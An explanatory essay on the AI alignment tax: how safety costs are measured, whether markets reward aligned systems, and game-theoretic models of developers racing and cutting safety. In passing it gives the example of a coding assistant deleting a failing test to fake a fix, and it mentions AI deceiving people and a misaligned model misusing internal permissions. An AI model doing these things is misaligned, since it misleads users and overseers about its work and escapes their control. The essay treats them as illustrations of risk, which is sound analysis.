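# Whether alignment costs make unsafe AI less attractive to build, and how much more safe designs cost

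## What alignment costs are and how they are counted

The alignment tax, also called the safety tax or alignment cost, is the extra cost of an AI system that acts as people intend, compared with a similar system built without that care. It can take the form of money, researchers' time, computing power, a later release or poorer performance. People who study AI safety disagree about how it affects the companies that build AI. Some hold that it protects the public because a system nobody can trust earns little, so developers must either invest in alignment or choose a safer design. Others hold that it tempts competing developers to neglect safety. Much of the dispute is about how large the cost is and whether a developer can avoid it, and settling either question requires a way to measure the cost.

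The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls a system misaligned when it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment is the work of preventing this. Misalignment is different from incompetence. For example, a coding assistant is misaligned if it deletes a failing test to make the program look repaired, but only incompetent if it cannot find the bug.

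Most of these systems are general large language models (LLMs), which people use for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. Developers build them in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training turns this base model into something people can use. Much of this second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the rest, based on human ratings or, in mathematics and code, automatic checks. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the system also costs money. Each answer from a trained model, a step called inference, takes computing power known as inference compute. Reasoning systems, which write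 out intermediate steps before they answer, need much more of it.

### The idea and its limits

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where many alignment researchers publish, calls the two ends of the scale "No Tax" and "Max Tax". With no tax, alignment takes nothing away from the system, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the maximum, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, real cases are likely to fall somewhere in between. The tax may also be negative in some cases, if safety work raises a system's performance or commercial value by more than it costs.

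The word "tax" is misleading in one respect, because no authority collects alignment costs. Some of these costs are skippable, meaning a developer can avoid them and still sell the product. A large skippable cost tempts developers to leave out the safety work, which they cannot do when the product needs that work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an advanced AI would foreseeably take longer because it requires extra code and testing and rules out always doing things the fastest way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, included the idea in a broader overview of alignment in a 2019 talk at the EA Global conference, and later posted the talk's main slide as *AI alignment landscape*. The forum essay *Pop culture alignment research and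 taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with popularizing the term "alignment tax".

Christiano saw two possible responses to the alignment tax. One is to pay it, which requires companies and governments willing to bear the extra cost and perhaps, as EA Forum's *Alignment tax* adds, some coordination so that whole groups pay together. The other is to reduce it until developers would pay without much persuasion. Researchers can do that by making existing algorithms easier to align, or by advancing other algorithms that are already easier to align.

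### Turning the cost into numbers

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is how much lower the aligned model scores on a capability than the unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate outputs. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pre-trained model into one aligned well enough to release.

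A performance tax measured in benchmark points is hard to translate into money, so Leike proposed converting the loss into inference compute. If the aligned model needs T% more computing power at the time of use to get back to the score Z, the tax on that capability is T%. One way to use the extra compute is to have the model produce several answers and keep the best.

Leike gives two examples of this calculation, one of which contains a mistake. In one example, an unaligned model produces 100 answers for 100 tasks. If the aligned model must always produce two answers to do as well, it produces 200, and the tax is 100%. In the other, the aligned model needs four answers, but only on 10% of tasks. Leike multiplies four by 10% and gets 40%, but the tax is actually 30%, because 90 tasks take one answer each and 10 take four, for a total of 130 answers. The 40% figure would be right only if the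 model produced one answer, discarded it and then produced four more. In general, needing n answers on a share p of tasks increases compute by p × (n − 1). The mistake doesn't undermine the method, but a difference of ten percentage points matters because Leike thought that a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

The conversion leaves out the computing power used to pick the best answer, and it breaks down where extra attempts do not help. A model that has learned to refuse a legitimate medical question may well refuse it on later attempts too, in which case no value of T restores the lost performance. For many other tasks, the measure is more natural now than when Leike wrote, because reasoning systems already use extra inference compute to improve accuracy. If a safety-trained model had to reason 20% longer to match its score from before safety training, its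 tax on that task would be about 20%.

Development costs differ because a developer pays most of them once and can spread them over every answer the model gives. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. He noted that most such costs do not depend on the model's size, so if a model is ten times as expensive, the same safety team adds a tenth as much in percentage terms. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts complexity of implementation as part of the alignment tax, alongside lost capability, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits their existing training process.

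Leike reported that the alignment steps delayed OpenAI by about nine months for GPT-3 and later by about three, because the team could reuse data and tools. He did not expect that saving to last, because more capable models will at some point need new techniques, and the infrastructure for those takes time to build.

How much a percentage tax adds also depends on what it is a percentage of. Leike imagines AI systems doing the alignment research for the next generation of AI, at a cost of 1% of what the new system costs to develop. A 1,000% tax on that research would raise its cost from 1% to 11% of the development cost, which a company might well accept. A 1,000% tax on every answer the finished product gives customers would be much harder to accept.

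*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, draws a similar division. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if its developers can have it ready about as soon. These categories match Leike's only roughly, since Kokotajlo's "cost" includes both Leike's development tax and the cost of extra inference compute. More importantly, Leike compares an aligned model with its own unaligned version, while Kokotajlo compares it with competing systems. A company well ahead of its rivals could still have the best product despite a large alignment tax, while even a small tax could lose customers for a company with no lead.

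Which kind of competitiveness matters depends on how AI development unfolds. Kokotajlo sketches a case in which the first sufficiently capable system improves itself very fast and gives its owners a decisive advantage. In that case, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. In another sketch, AI agents take over the economy over decades, so delay hardly matters and the designs that combine low cost with high performance win. He offered these as illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show why one writer can consider a safety method viable while another considers it hopeless. He tentatively thought that training advanced systems to hold human values would be slow to get right but cheap once it worked, so it suited the gradual case much better than the sudden one.

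The tax can also change as the technology grows more powerful. *Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats it as the ratio of safety investment to capability investment at each level of capability. Some safety problems need to be solved only once, and the solution is cheap to apply afterward; builders can keep using fire-resistant materials in larger buildings, for example. Others need new solutions as the technology advances. In computer security, each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Most technologies have both kinds of problem. Cotton-Barratt thinks the ratio's peak matters most. If safety never needs more than 0.1% of capability spending, coordination is fairly easy, but if it ever needs 1,000 times capability spending, very serious coordination is required. How suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts also matter.

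The required spending also depends on how much risk people will accept, so his model has a separate curve for each level of risk. This makes the tax hard to estimate from experience. A precaution against a failure with a 1% chance will look like wasted money in 99 cases out of 100, but *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* points out that the absence of the failure does not show that preparing for it was a mistake.

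### Added safeguards, safe designs and the choice of baseline

Developers can try to make AI safe in two broad ways, and the costs of each need a different comparison. They can add safeguards to a general LLM, such as further training to refuse dangerous requests, filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, monitors, and testing before release. Or they can build a safe-by-design system, whose training objective or structure is meant to keep certain dangers from arising. One example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The two approaches can overlap, since a developer can also put filters around a safe-by-design system.

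When safeguards are added to a model, the obvious comparison is the same model without them. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax this way, as the pre-trained model's score on a set of general tests minus its score after safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, uses a later baseline, the reasoning model immediately before safety training, and counts no tax on reasoning if the model's reasoning score has not fallen since then. A pre-trained model has not yet learned to be helpful, so using it as the baseline can mix the effects of safety training with those of the rest of post-training.

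Whether InstructGPT's alignment tax was positive or negative depends on how it is measured. OpenAI found that the model's scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation, which is a positive tax. But Leike reports that people on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. By that measure, the tax was strongly negative. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, notes that the measured effects depend on how researchers train and test the models. It sensibly recommends measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety must reduce usefulness.

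*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* presents a harder objection, that training on human feedback provides no safety worth mentioning and, even if it did, would stop working on far more capable models. If so, a low tax measured on today's chatbots is only the cost of making a chatbot behave well, and we can infer little from it about the cost of aligning something more dangerous. This caution seems right, but the measurements can still be of some use in judging today's products.

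The alignment cost of a safe-by-design system is measured by how much more computing power, money or time it needs to match a general LLM on the same task, because there is no otherwise identical system without the safeguards to compare it with. A figure such as "ten times as expensive" is therefore meaningful only for a stated task and level of performance. A chess engine on a phone plays better than any human champion using very little computing power, but it cannot draft a letter however much computing power it has. A design might also match a general LLM on routine questions using little computing power but need far more on hard ones, or never match it on those.

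The remaining choice is which general LLM to compare a safe design with, and at what scale. Both choices also matter when comparing ordinary designs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the transformer, the network structure behind most leading models today, brought a gain equivalent to roughly seven times as much compute, with the caveat that the figure may depend on the method of evaluation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) then found that the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer depends on how much compute the developer uses, so no single multiple describes it. The same paper found that progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and be zero against another. A safe design that keeps pace with general LLMs in a small experiment could therefore fall behind at commercial scale.

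A fair estimate of a safe-by-design system's efficiency gap also has to state whether it includes the cost of training any general LLM whose outputs the system learned from. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and Bengio and colleagues describe cases in which as few as 1,000 examples were enough to produce a highly capable student. The student's training cost is small because it excludes the cost of the teacher. A safe-by-design system trained on a general LLM's outputs would look cheap for the same reason if the LLM's training were left out.

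## The case that unsafe AI will not sell

According to the market argument, AI developers will pay for alignment even if they care only about revenue, because their products are useless without it. Buyers will not pay for a system that ignores instructions, invents facts or breaks the law. People who make this argument often conflate it with a second claim, that aligning a general LLM can cost so much that a safe-by-design system becomes the cheaper way to make something people will buy. The second claim depends on the first, because a developer whose unaligned product sells well has no need to compare two ways of aligning it.

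### Alignment as ordinary product work

The simplest defence of the market argument treats alignment as part of making the product work. In his 2026 essay *AI Alignment is the Default*, the blogger Nicholas Decker compares it to aviation safety, which improves without a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. Investigators trace a crash to metal fatigue in an engine, inspections follow, and crashes from that cause stop. Engineers also test, build in redundancy and watch for warning signs without waiting for an accident. Decker expects AI safety to develop similarly, because the same techniques make a system both more capable and aligned. "An aligned AI is simply a capable one," he writes. He was arguing against *AI 2040*, a plan to pause development at a high level of capability and use AI to research alignment before going further. He thinks a separate research period would achieve little,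 since alignment consists of patching particular faults in particular systems.

Decker's aviation example relies partly on regulation. After the engine failure, he says, "we mandate inspections", so an airline cannot legally save money by skipping them. The analogy is decent evidence that engineers can make a dangerous technology safe one fault at a time, but weaker evidence that companies would do so to increase sales. One of Decker's readers raised a similar problem with his proposal to have AI systems monitor each other, which is that a developer can leave out the monitoring to save money and release its model before its competitors do. The same reader objected that training may only teach a model how its developers expect it to behave, in which case buyers would see nothing wrong.

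Decker also says that delaying a release to fix problems is "the prerogative of a company with market power", so he prefers a monopoly to a crowded field. This is an awkward concession for a defender of the market argument, because it suggests that companies will fix problems most reliably when they have few competitors, while the argument relies on customers being able to take their money elsewhere.

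Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, gave a fuller account in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* in August 2019. He predicted that AI would improve gradually, so systems would fail in minor ways before they could fail catastrophically. He expected researchers to respond by fixing the underlying problem instead of hacking around it and redeploying. He estimated a chance of about 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future, though he called the figure extremely rough. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) shortens this to a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe, which is a broader claim. Shah's optimism depended heavily on gradual progress. He guessed that the chance of disaster would be 70% or more if AI went from below human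 level to vastly above it in a week.

Shah's example of researchers fixing a problem was fairness. After someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought that was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports his prediction about researchers, but it is evidence against the claim that unsafe AI will not sell, because a known fault did not keep the systems off the market.

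The interviewers asked Shah whether competition would push developers to build more powerful AI despite safety failures. He thought this "somewhat untrue", mainly because developers who caused human extinction would die too. He also doubted that there would be a single moment when somebody had won the race. He thought extinction would almost certainly involve an AI deceiving people, and he expected people to notice milder deception first.

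This reply relies on developers' fear of dying rather than their revenue, so it could hold even if a dangerous system would sell well. But fear gives developers less reason for caution than the danger warrants, because a developer that weighs only the loss to its own staff and shareholders leaves out the loss to several billion other people. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller and so is missing from the price.

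By 2026 Shah was head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. Speaking for himself in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he still expected people to foresee many of the problems and act on them. But he was not much reassured by how well current models behave, because his original worry was about supervising systems whose reasoning people cannot follow, and he thought current models did not yet pose that problem. If he is right, the strong sales of well-behaved chatbots show only that customers pay for alignment on work they can check.

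Shah also thinks that alignment research looks very similar to capabilities research, so AI that speeds up one should speed up the other, as long as the company is willing to spend computing power on it. But the market argument is supposed to establish that companies will be willing. As evidence that DeepMind cares, Shah mentions that it has had an AGI safety team since well before he joined, although "they didn't need to have it". This speaks well of DeepMind, but it also means the team was an optional expense, since the company's products would have sold without it.

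Shah says there is little room for such choices. A model like Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements at once, including speed, following instructions and speaking several languages, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make one of the others worse. Companies therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. Shah advises outsiders to treat a company as apathetic, tell it exactly what to do and explain why doing so will not hurt anything else it cares about. He can imagine companies competing on safety if they accepted an independent scorecard, such as AI Lab Watch, and could advertise themselves as the safest, but he wasn't sure that AI Lab Watch was useful yet.

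### What buyers and governments will accept

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gets most of its revenue from businesses, and its founders say that these customers reward safety. Fortune (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying that "businesses value trust and reliability". Daniela Amodei, the company's president, explained in a talk at Stanford's business school, published by McDowell (2026), that businesses dislike risk and that none of them asks for a model that makes up more facts or produces harmful answers. In the Fortune feature *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win over large companies.

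Anthropic has an obvious incentive to say that its customers value safety, and a customer might choose Claude simply because it writes good code. Dario Amodei himself grew concerned before he left OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*.

The exception that Daniela Amodei described is more telling. She said that safety and business had been completely aligned until recently, but that there was now a tension over timing. Anthropic had held back its Mythos class of models from general release because they could be used in cyber warfare, and its customers "all would love to use it". Buyers wanted the product before the company thought it safe to sell. To its credit, Anthropic gave up those sales for the sake of its mission, but the market did not make it do so.

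Customers will pay to avoid AI failures that hurt them, such as a model inventing a figure in a client's report. Risk-averse businesses will object far less to failures that harm people who never bought anything, such as someone using a model to break into a hospital's computers. The race argument, which holds that competition keeps developers from paying for safety, applies most strongly to this second kind of harm. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed a general version of that worry to Axios (2025), saying that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it from becoming unsafe.

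Governments could keep dangerous AI systems off the market even if customers are indifferent to the danger, and some supporters of the market argument expect them to. No drug regulator would approve a medicine with a 10% chance of killing everybody, and a company's board or a national security agency would probably not accept those odds from an AI system. Smaller risks could also delay deployment, because businesses cannot use a model widely if it might break the law on their behalf. Current alignment methods rely heavily on people judging a model's work, and people cannot reliably judge 100,000 lines of code that they do not understand. Alignment would then be the main limit on deployment. A company with a convincing alignment solution could release its system while a rival whose system was more capable but not convincingly aligned had to wait, so even someone who cared only about beating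 other companies or countries would have good reason to fund alignment research.

If the public and governments do react that way, their reaction is the best reason to think that advanced AI differs from ordinary products. But they would have to react before the dangerous release and be able to tell which systems were dangerous. The argument also applies only to released systems. Shah points out that a misaligned model can cause trouble more easily inside the company that built it than outside, because it has many permissions there. A developer might also profit from using such a model for its own research or programming without selling it.

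### When safety pays for itself

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the tax can be negative because some safety work makes a system more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings. GPT-4 is more useful and better behaved than the base model OpenAI built it from. Leading developers all use RLHF, and the essay suggests they do so more because they could not compete without it than because they worry about catastrophe. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* likewise calls RLHF "competitively required".

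A closely related idea is the alignment windfall, an investment that a company expects both to help with alignment and to raise its profits within about a year. Suppose a company sells an AI research assistant to scientists who stake their reputations on its answers. If the assistant breaks each task into small steps that a person can check, its answers become more reliable and it becomes easier to supervise. The company would want to do this even if it had no interest in AI safety. However, a company can only pursue the windfalls it knows about, and it has a motive to keep any new ones it finds secret from competitors.

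*Who aligns the alignment researchers*, an essay on the EA Forum, seems to take the opposite view, claiming that alignment earns money only insofar as it improves capabilities. But safety work that improves capabilities is what people mean by a negative alignment tax, so the disagreement is about how much safety work does this.

Several readers of the negative-tax essay thought RLHF made the exception look bigger than it is. Comparing GPT-4 with its base model raises the baseline problem again, because the comparison combines the effects of training to answer questions, which customers want, and training to refuse dangerous ones, which some customers complain about. One commenter doubted that leaving out harmlessness training would reduce capabilities at all. Another pointed out that alignment still has a cost if the company could get a larger improvement by spending the same money elsewhere.

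The essay's other main example, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, is weaker. The essay presents o1 as the strongest evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both capability and alignment, and cites a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to harmful requests. A commenter replied that OpenAI's public documents don't show whether the company trained o1 this way.

A stronger objection seems to be that safety work might make AI more useful on average while the easiest advanced system to build remains dangerous. The essay's defenders accept this in the comments. They make the narrower claim that researchers may discover techniques so useful that even "greedy capitalists" would have to adopt them, and that people should look for such techniques. This is a reasonable research strategy, but they may not exist for the most serious risks.

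Alignment may also become cheaper. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* compares alignment to solar and wind power, which were expensive for decades and now cost less than fossil fuels in many regions. AE Studio compares it to precision-guided weapons, which went from million-dollar prototypes to affordable components. But public support helped pay for both technologies while they were still expensive. The first essay lists policy support among the causes, and the second refers to sustained military research. These examples give some reason to expect the cost of alignment to fall with investment, but they do not show that ordinary buyers will fund it until then.

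A negative tax also complicates the claim about safe-by-design systems. If added safeguards make a general LLM more valuable, its developer will pay for them and has less reason to try another design. Expensive safeguards would give the developer more reason to switch, but also more reason to leave the safeguards out. The choice depends on how well the unaligned product sells.

### A worked example

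The numbers in this example are fictitious. An aligned product brings in V = 100 and costs c = 40 to build before any spending on alignment. The developer can align it with added safeguards that cost a, or use a safe-by-design system that costs d = 20 more than the basic product, counting any lost performance. The developer can also skip alignment and sell an unaligned product for R. It then bears h of the resulting harm, through lawsuits for example, and other people bear the rest. Its profit is 100 − 40 − a with safeguards, 100 − 40 − d with the safe design, and R − 40 − h with neither.

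| R | h | a | d | Profit with safeguards | Profit with safe design | Profit if unaligned | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 45 | 40 | −15 | Safeguards |
| 30 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 | −15 | Safe design |
| 100 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 45 | 40 | 55 | Unaligned |
| 100 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 55 | Unaligned |
| 100 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 45 | 40 | 35 | Safeguards |
| 100 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 35 | Safe design |
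| 30 | 5 | 70 | 70 | −10 | −10 | −15 | Build nothing |

When buyers will pay only 30 for an unaligned product, the developer pays for alignment and switches to the safe design when the price of safeguards rises from 15 to 30, as the market argument claims. Neither happens when buyers will pay 100 for the product whether or not it is aligned. The safe design is still cheaper than safeguards at 30, but the developer skips both because that earns more, 55. If the developer must bear 25 of the harm instead of 5, it again pays for alignment and switches to the safe design when the price of safeguards rises, even though buyers still do not care.

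A developer prefers to skip alignment when the cheaper of a and d exceeds (V − R) + h, which is the revenue it would lose by skipping plus the harm it would have to pay for. With R = 30 and h = 5, this limit is 75. With R = 100, it falls to 5, and raising h to 25 raises it only to 25. A safe design costing 20 is then just 5 below the limit. If it cost 26 and safeguards cost 30, the developer would go back to selling the unaligned product.

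The unaligned product can also be more profitable even if it is worse than the aligned one. With h = 5 and safeguards at 15, it only has to sell for more than 90. The choice also depends on the developer, because alignment costs some developers more than others. Suppose that R is 60 and a newcomer with no safety team would have to spend at least 50 on alignment. It would earn 10 if it did so and 15 if it skipped alignment. An established company that could add safeguards for 15 would earn 45 with them, so it would have no financial reason to skip them.

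The example also shows how two people who assume different values of R can disagree about whether the same safety work will make or lose money. If R = 30, spending 15 on safeguards raises revenue by 70, so the alignment tax is strongly negative. If R = 100, the same spending adds no revenue and is a net cost.

Real safety spending is a mixture of the two. Suppose the wholly unaligned product is nearly worthless, with R = 30, and safeguards cost 15. Of this, 5 goes on training the model to follow instructions, which raises the price to 100. The other 10 goes on tests for dangers that buyers never see. If the developer pays for the training, skips the tests and bears 5 of the harm, it earns 100 − 40 − 5 − 5 = 50, compared with 45 for doing everything and 40 for the safe design. So even if unaligned AI is unsellable, the developer may still leave out the part of alignment that protects everyone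 else.

A high alignment cost deters unsafe systems only where developers cannot skip it. In the last row of the table, nobody builds the system because alignment costs 70 and the unaligned product sells for only 30. If the unaligned product sold for 100, it would earn 55, while both aligned versions would lose 10.

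## The case that competing developers will skip the cost

According to the race argument, a developer that pays for safety may lose to one that does not, so competition pushes them all to spend less on it than they would like. The 2025 paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that model development could outpace safeguards and safety investment. OpenAI, itself a developer, raised the same worry in its charter, which mentions "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". This can happen even if no developer is reckless, because one that sincerely prefers a slow, careful industry might still hurry if it expects its rivals to.

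Several researchers have turned the argument into formal models. This helps because they have to state exactly what a developer gains by cutting corners and what it loses if something goes wrong. Changing one of these assumptions can eliminate the predicted corner-cutting.

### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e, for enmity, is how much the teams mind losing. At e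 = 0 they do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins unless its capability is more than 0.1 below its rival's. That gives it a 59.5% chance of winning, and its AI would work in 90% of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until their safety is 0.5. If one team then cut to 0.4, it would again have a 59.5% chance of winning, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to about 0.24. Safety of 0.5 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is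 now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both chose complete safety.

The same comparison gives the general rule. With n teams, a small cut of ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating an equally safe rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases when the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), and if that exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases. It rises with µ, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by cutting safety.

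Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
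| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More information makes the race more dangerous than complete ignorance does, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. If the leader is ahead by Δ, it can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e before the second team would gain by undercutting it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

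Extra teams can occasionally lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Teams in this model cut corners on safety because doing so improves their chances of winning and they badly want to win. They don't do it because somebody else would bear the harm, since a disaster would leave the winner with nothing. Every team chooses complete safety at e = 0, but at e = 1 a team that expects to lose would be no worse off in a disaster. The model also covers only a single race in which each team chooses its safety level once, so it fits a sprint towards a decisive breakthrough better than an industry that releases new AI systems every few months.

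### When computing power gets cheaper

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all the developers. A disaster denies everyone the prize and can impose a further cost on each of them. Performance and safety depend on computing power as follows:

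- performance: p = B × X_p^β
- safety: s = A × X_s^α ÷ p^θ

X_p and X_s are the computing power used for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive each kind of work is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly the output of each kind of work grows with computing power. The safety tax depends on θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. The result s is the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance that it does not cause one.

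Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that computing power becomes so cheap that a developer buys four times as much for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double the odds of safety, but the better performance divides them by 2^θ. If θ = 2, odds of 4 to 1 fall to 2 to 1, so the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 80% to 67%. To keep the odds at 4 to 1, the developer would need 16 times as much computing power for safety, rather than four times. If θ = 0.5, the original purchase raises the chance to 85%. In general, multiplying both amounts by c multiplies s by c^(α − βθ), so increasing both by the same factor reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β.

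This calculation assumes a fixed division of computing power between safety and performance. A developer could protect safety by moving computing power away from performance, but it would then be less likely to win. When Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for identical developers, cheaper computing power lowered safety when θ was above α/β and raised it when θ was below. They checked this and their other main results at many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them.

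When θ is low, a developer can use cheaper computing power to improve performance without undoing its safety work. When θ is negative, better performance makes the system easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this could happen when buyers count only safe systems as good ones, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. A negative θ is thus the market argument in mathematical form. But even when θ is zero, a chip used for safety can't be used for performance, so developers are still tempted to move some chips from safety to performance. That temptation disappears completely only if the safety work itself helps the developer win.

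The value of θ for advanced AI is unknown. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, but this is weak evidence about systems that could cause a disaster. Anyone who wants to make AI safer by taxing or subsidising chips would need to know whether θ is above or below α/β.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it also makes the AI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. According to an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms because each has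 enough for both safety and speed. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk.

### Which developer to subsidise

A government or a cloud provider could also charge developers different prices for computing power. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend its subsidized computing power on safety instead of performance. This fits Decker's view that a company with market power is able to wait. A smaller subsidy may raise the risk, because the developer uses it to compete harder. Even a large subsidy doesn't guarantee safety if the developer wants better performance for its own sake, for example because it values having advanced AI sooner.

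Suppose one developer is better than its rival at turning computing power into performance. If safety gets much harder as performance rises (a high θ), subsidising the leader is better than subsidising the weaker developer, because two evenly matched developers have the strongest reason to cut corners. At the highest values of θ in the paper's example, where the subsidy halves the price, giving no subsidy is better still. If θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker one is better, because a subsidy for the leader would push the weaker one to cut corners to keep up.

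Subsidising the more careful developer can backfire too. Suppose one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does. Giving this careful developer cheap computing power puts pressure on the rival, which responds by neglecting safety. Subsidising the careless developer instead takes pressure off it, and the careful one gives up less safety to keep up. For many values in the model, subsidising the careless developer is safer. The results are more intuitive when the developers disagree about how hard safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise the other one. This may not hold if the disagreement is mild or the loser can also cause a disaster.

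### When everyone shares the disaster

Shah gave one reason to expect caution, which is that a company's leaders would die in a catastrophe along with everybody else. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone. If a developer suffers the same disaster whether it or its rival builds the AI, the harm cancels out when the developer compares its options. Tan calls the resulting cases, in which developers deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, the "suicide region".

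Suppose the first developer to deploy an AI has an 80% chance of winning a prize of 100 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which every developer loses 1,000. A developer that deploys first has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If it waits and its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, its expected payoff is −200. Deploying first is better by 80, no matter how large the loss from a disaster. But if both waited, both would get 0.

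With a disaster cost of 300, the developer would still deploy, but would expect to gain 20. The suicide region gets larger as the disaster gets worse because developers make the same decision but expect a loss in more of the cases where they deploy.

The conclusion assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that the danger is the same whoever deploys. If rushing raises the chance of disaster to 30%, deploying first is worth −230 and waiting is worth −200, so the developer waits. Tan also describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can decide whether to start racing. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan thinks his own model better describes a race already under way. That may be right if developers are committed to deploying, but whether they are is the question in dispute.

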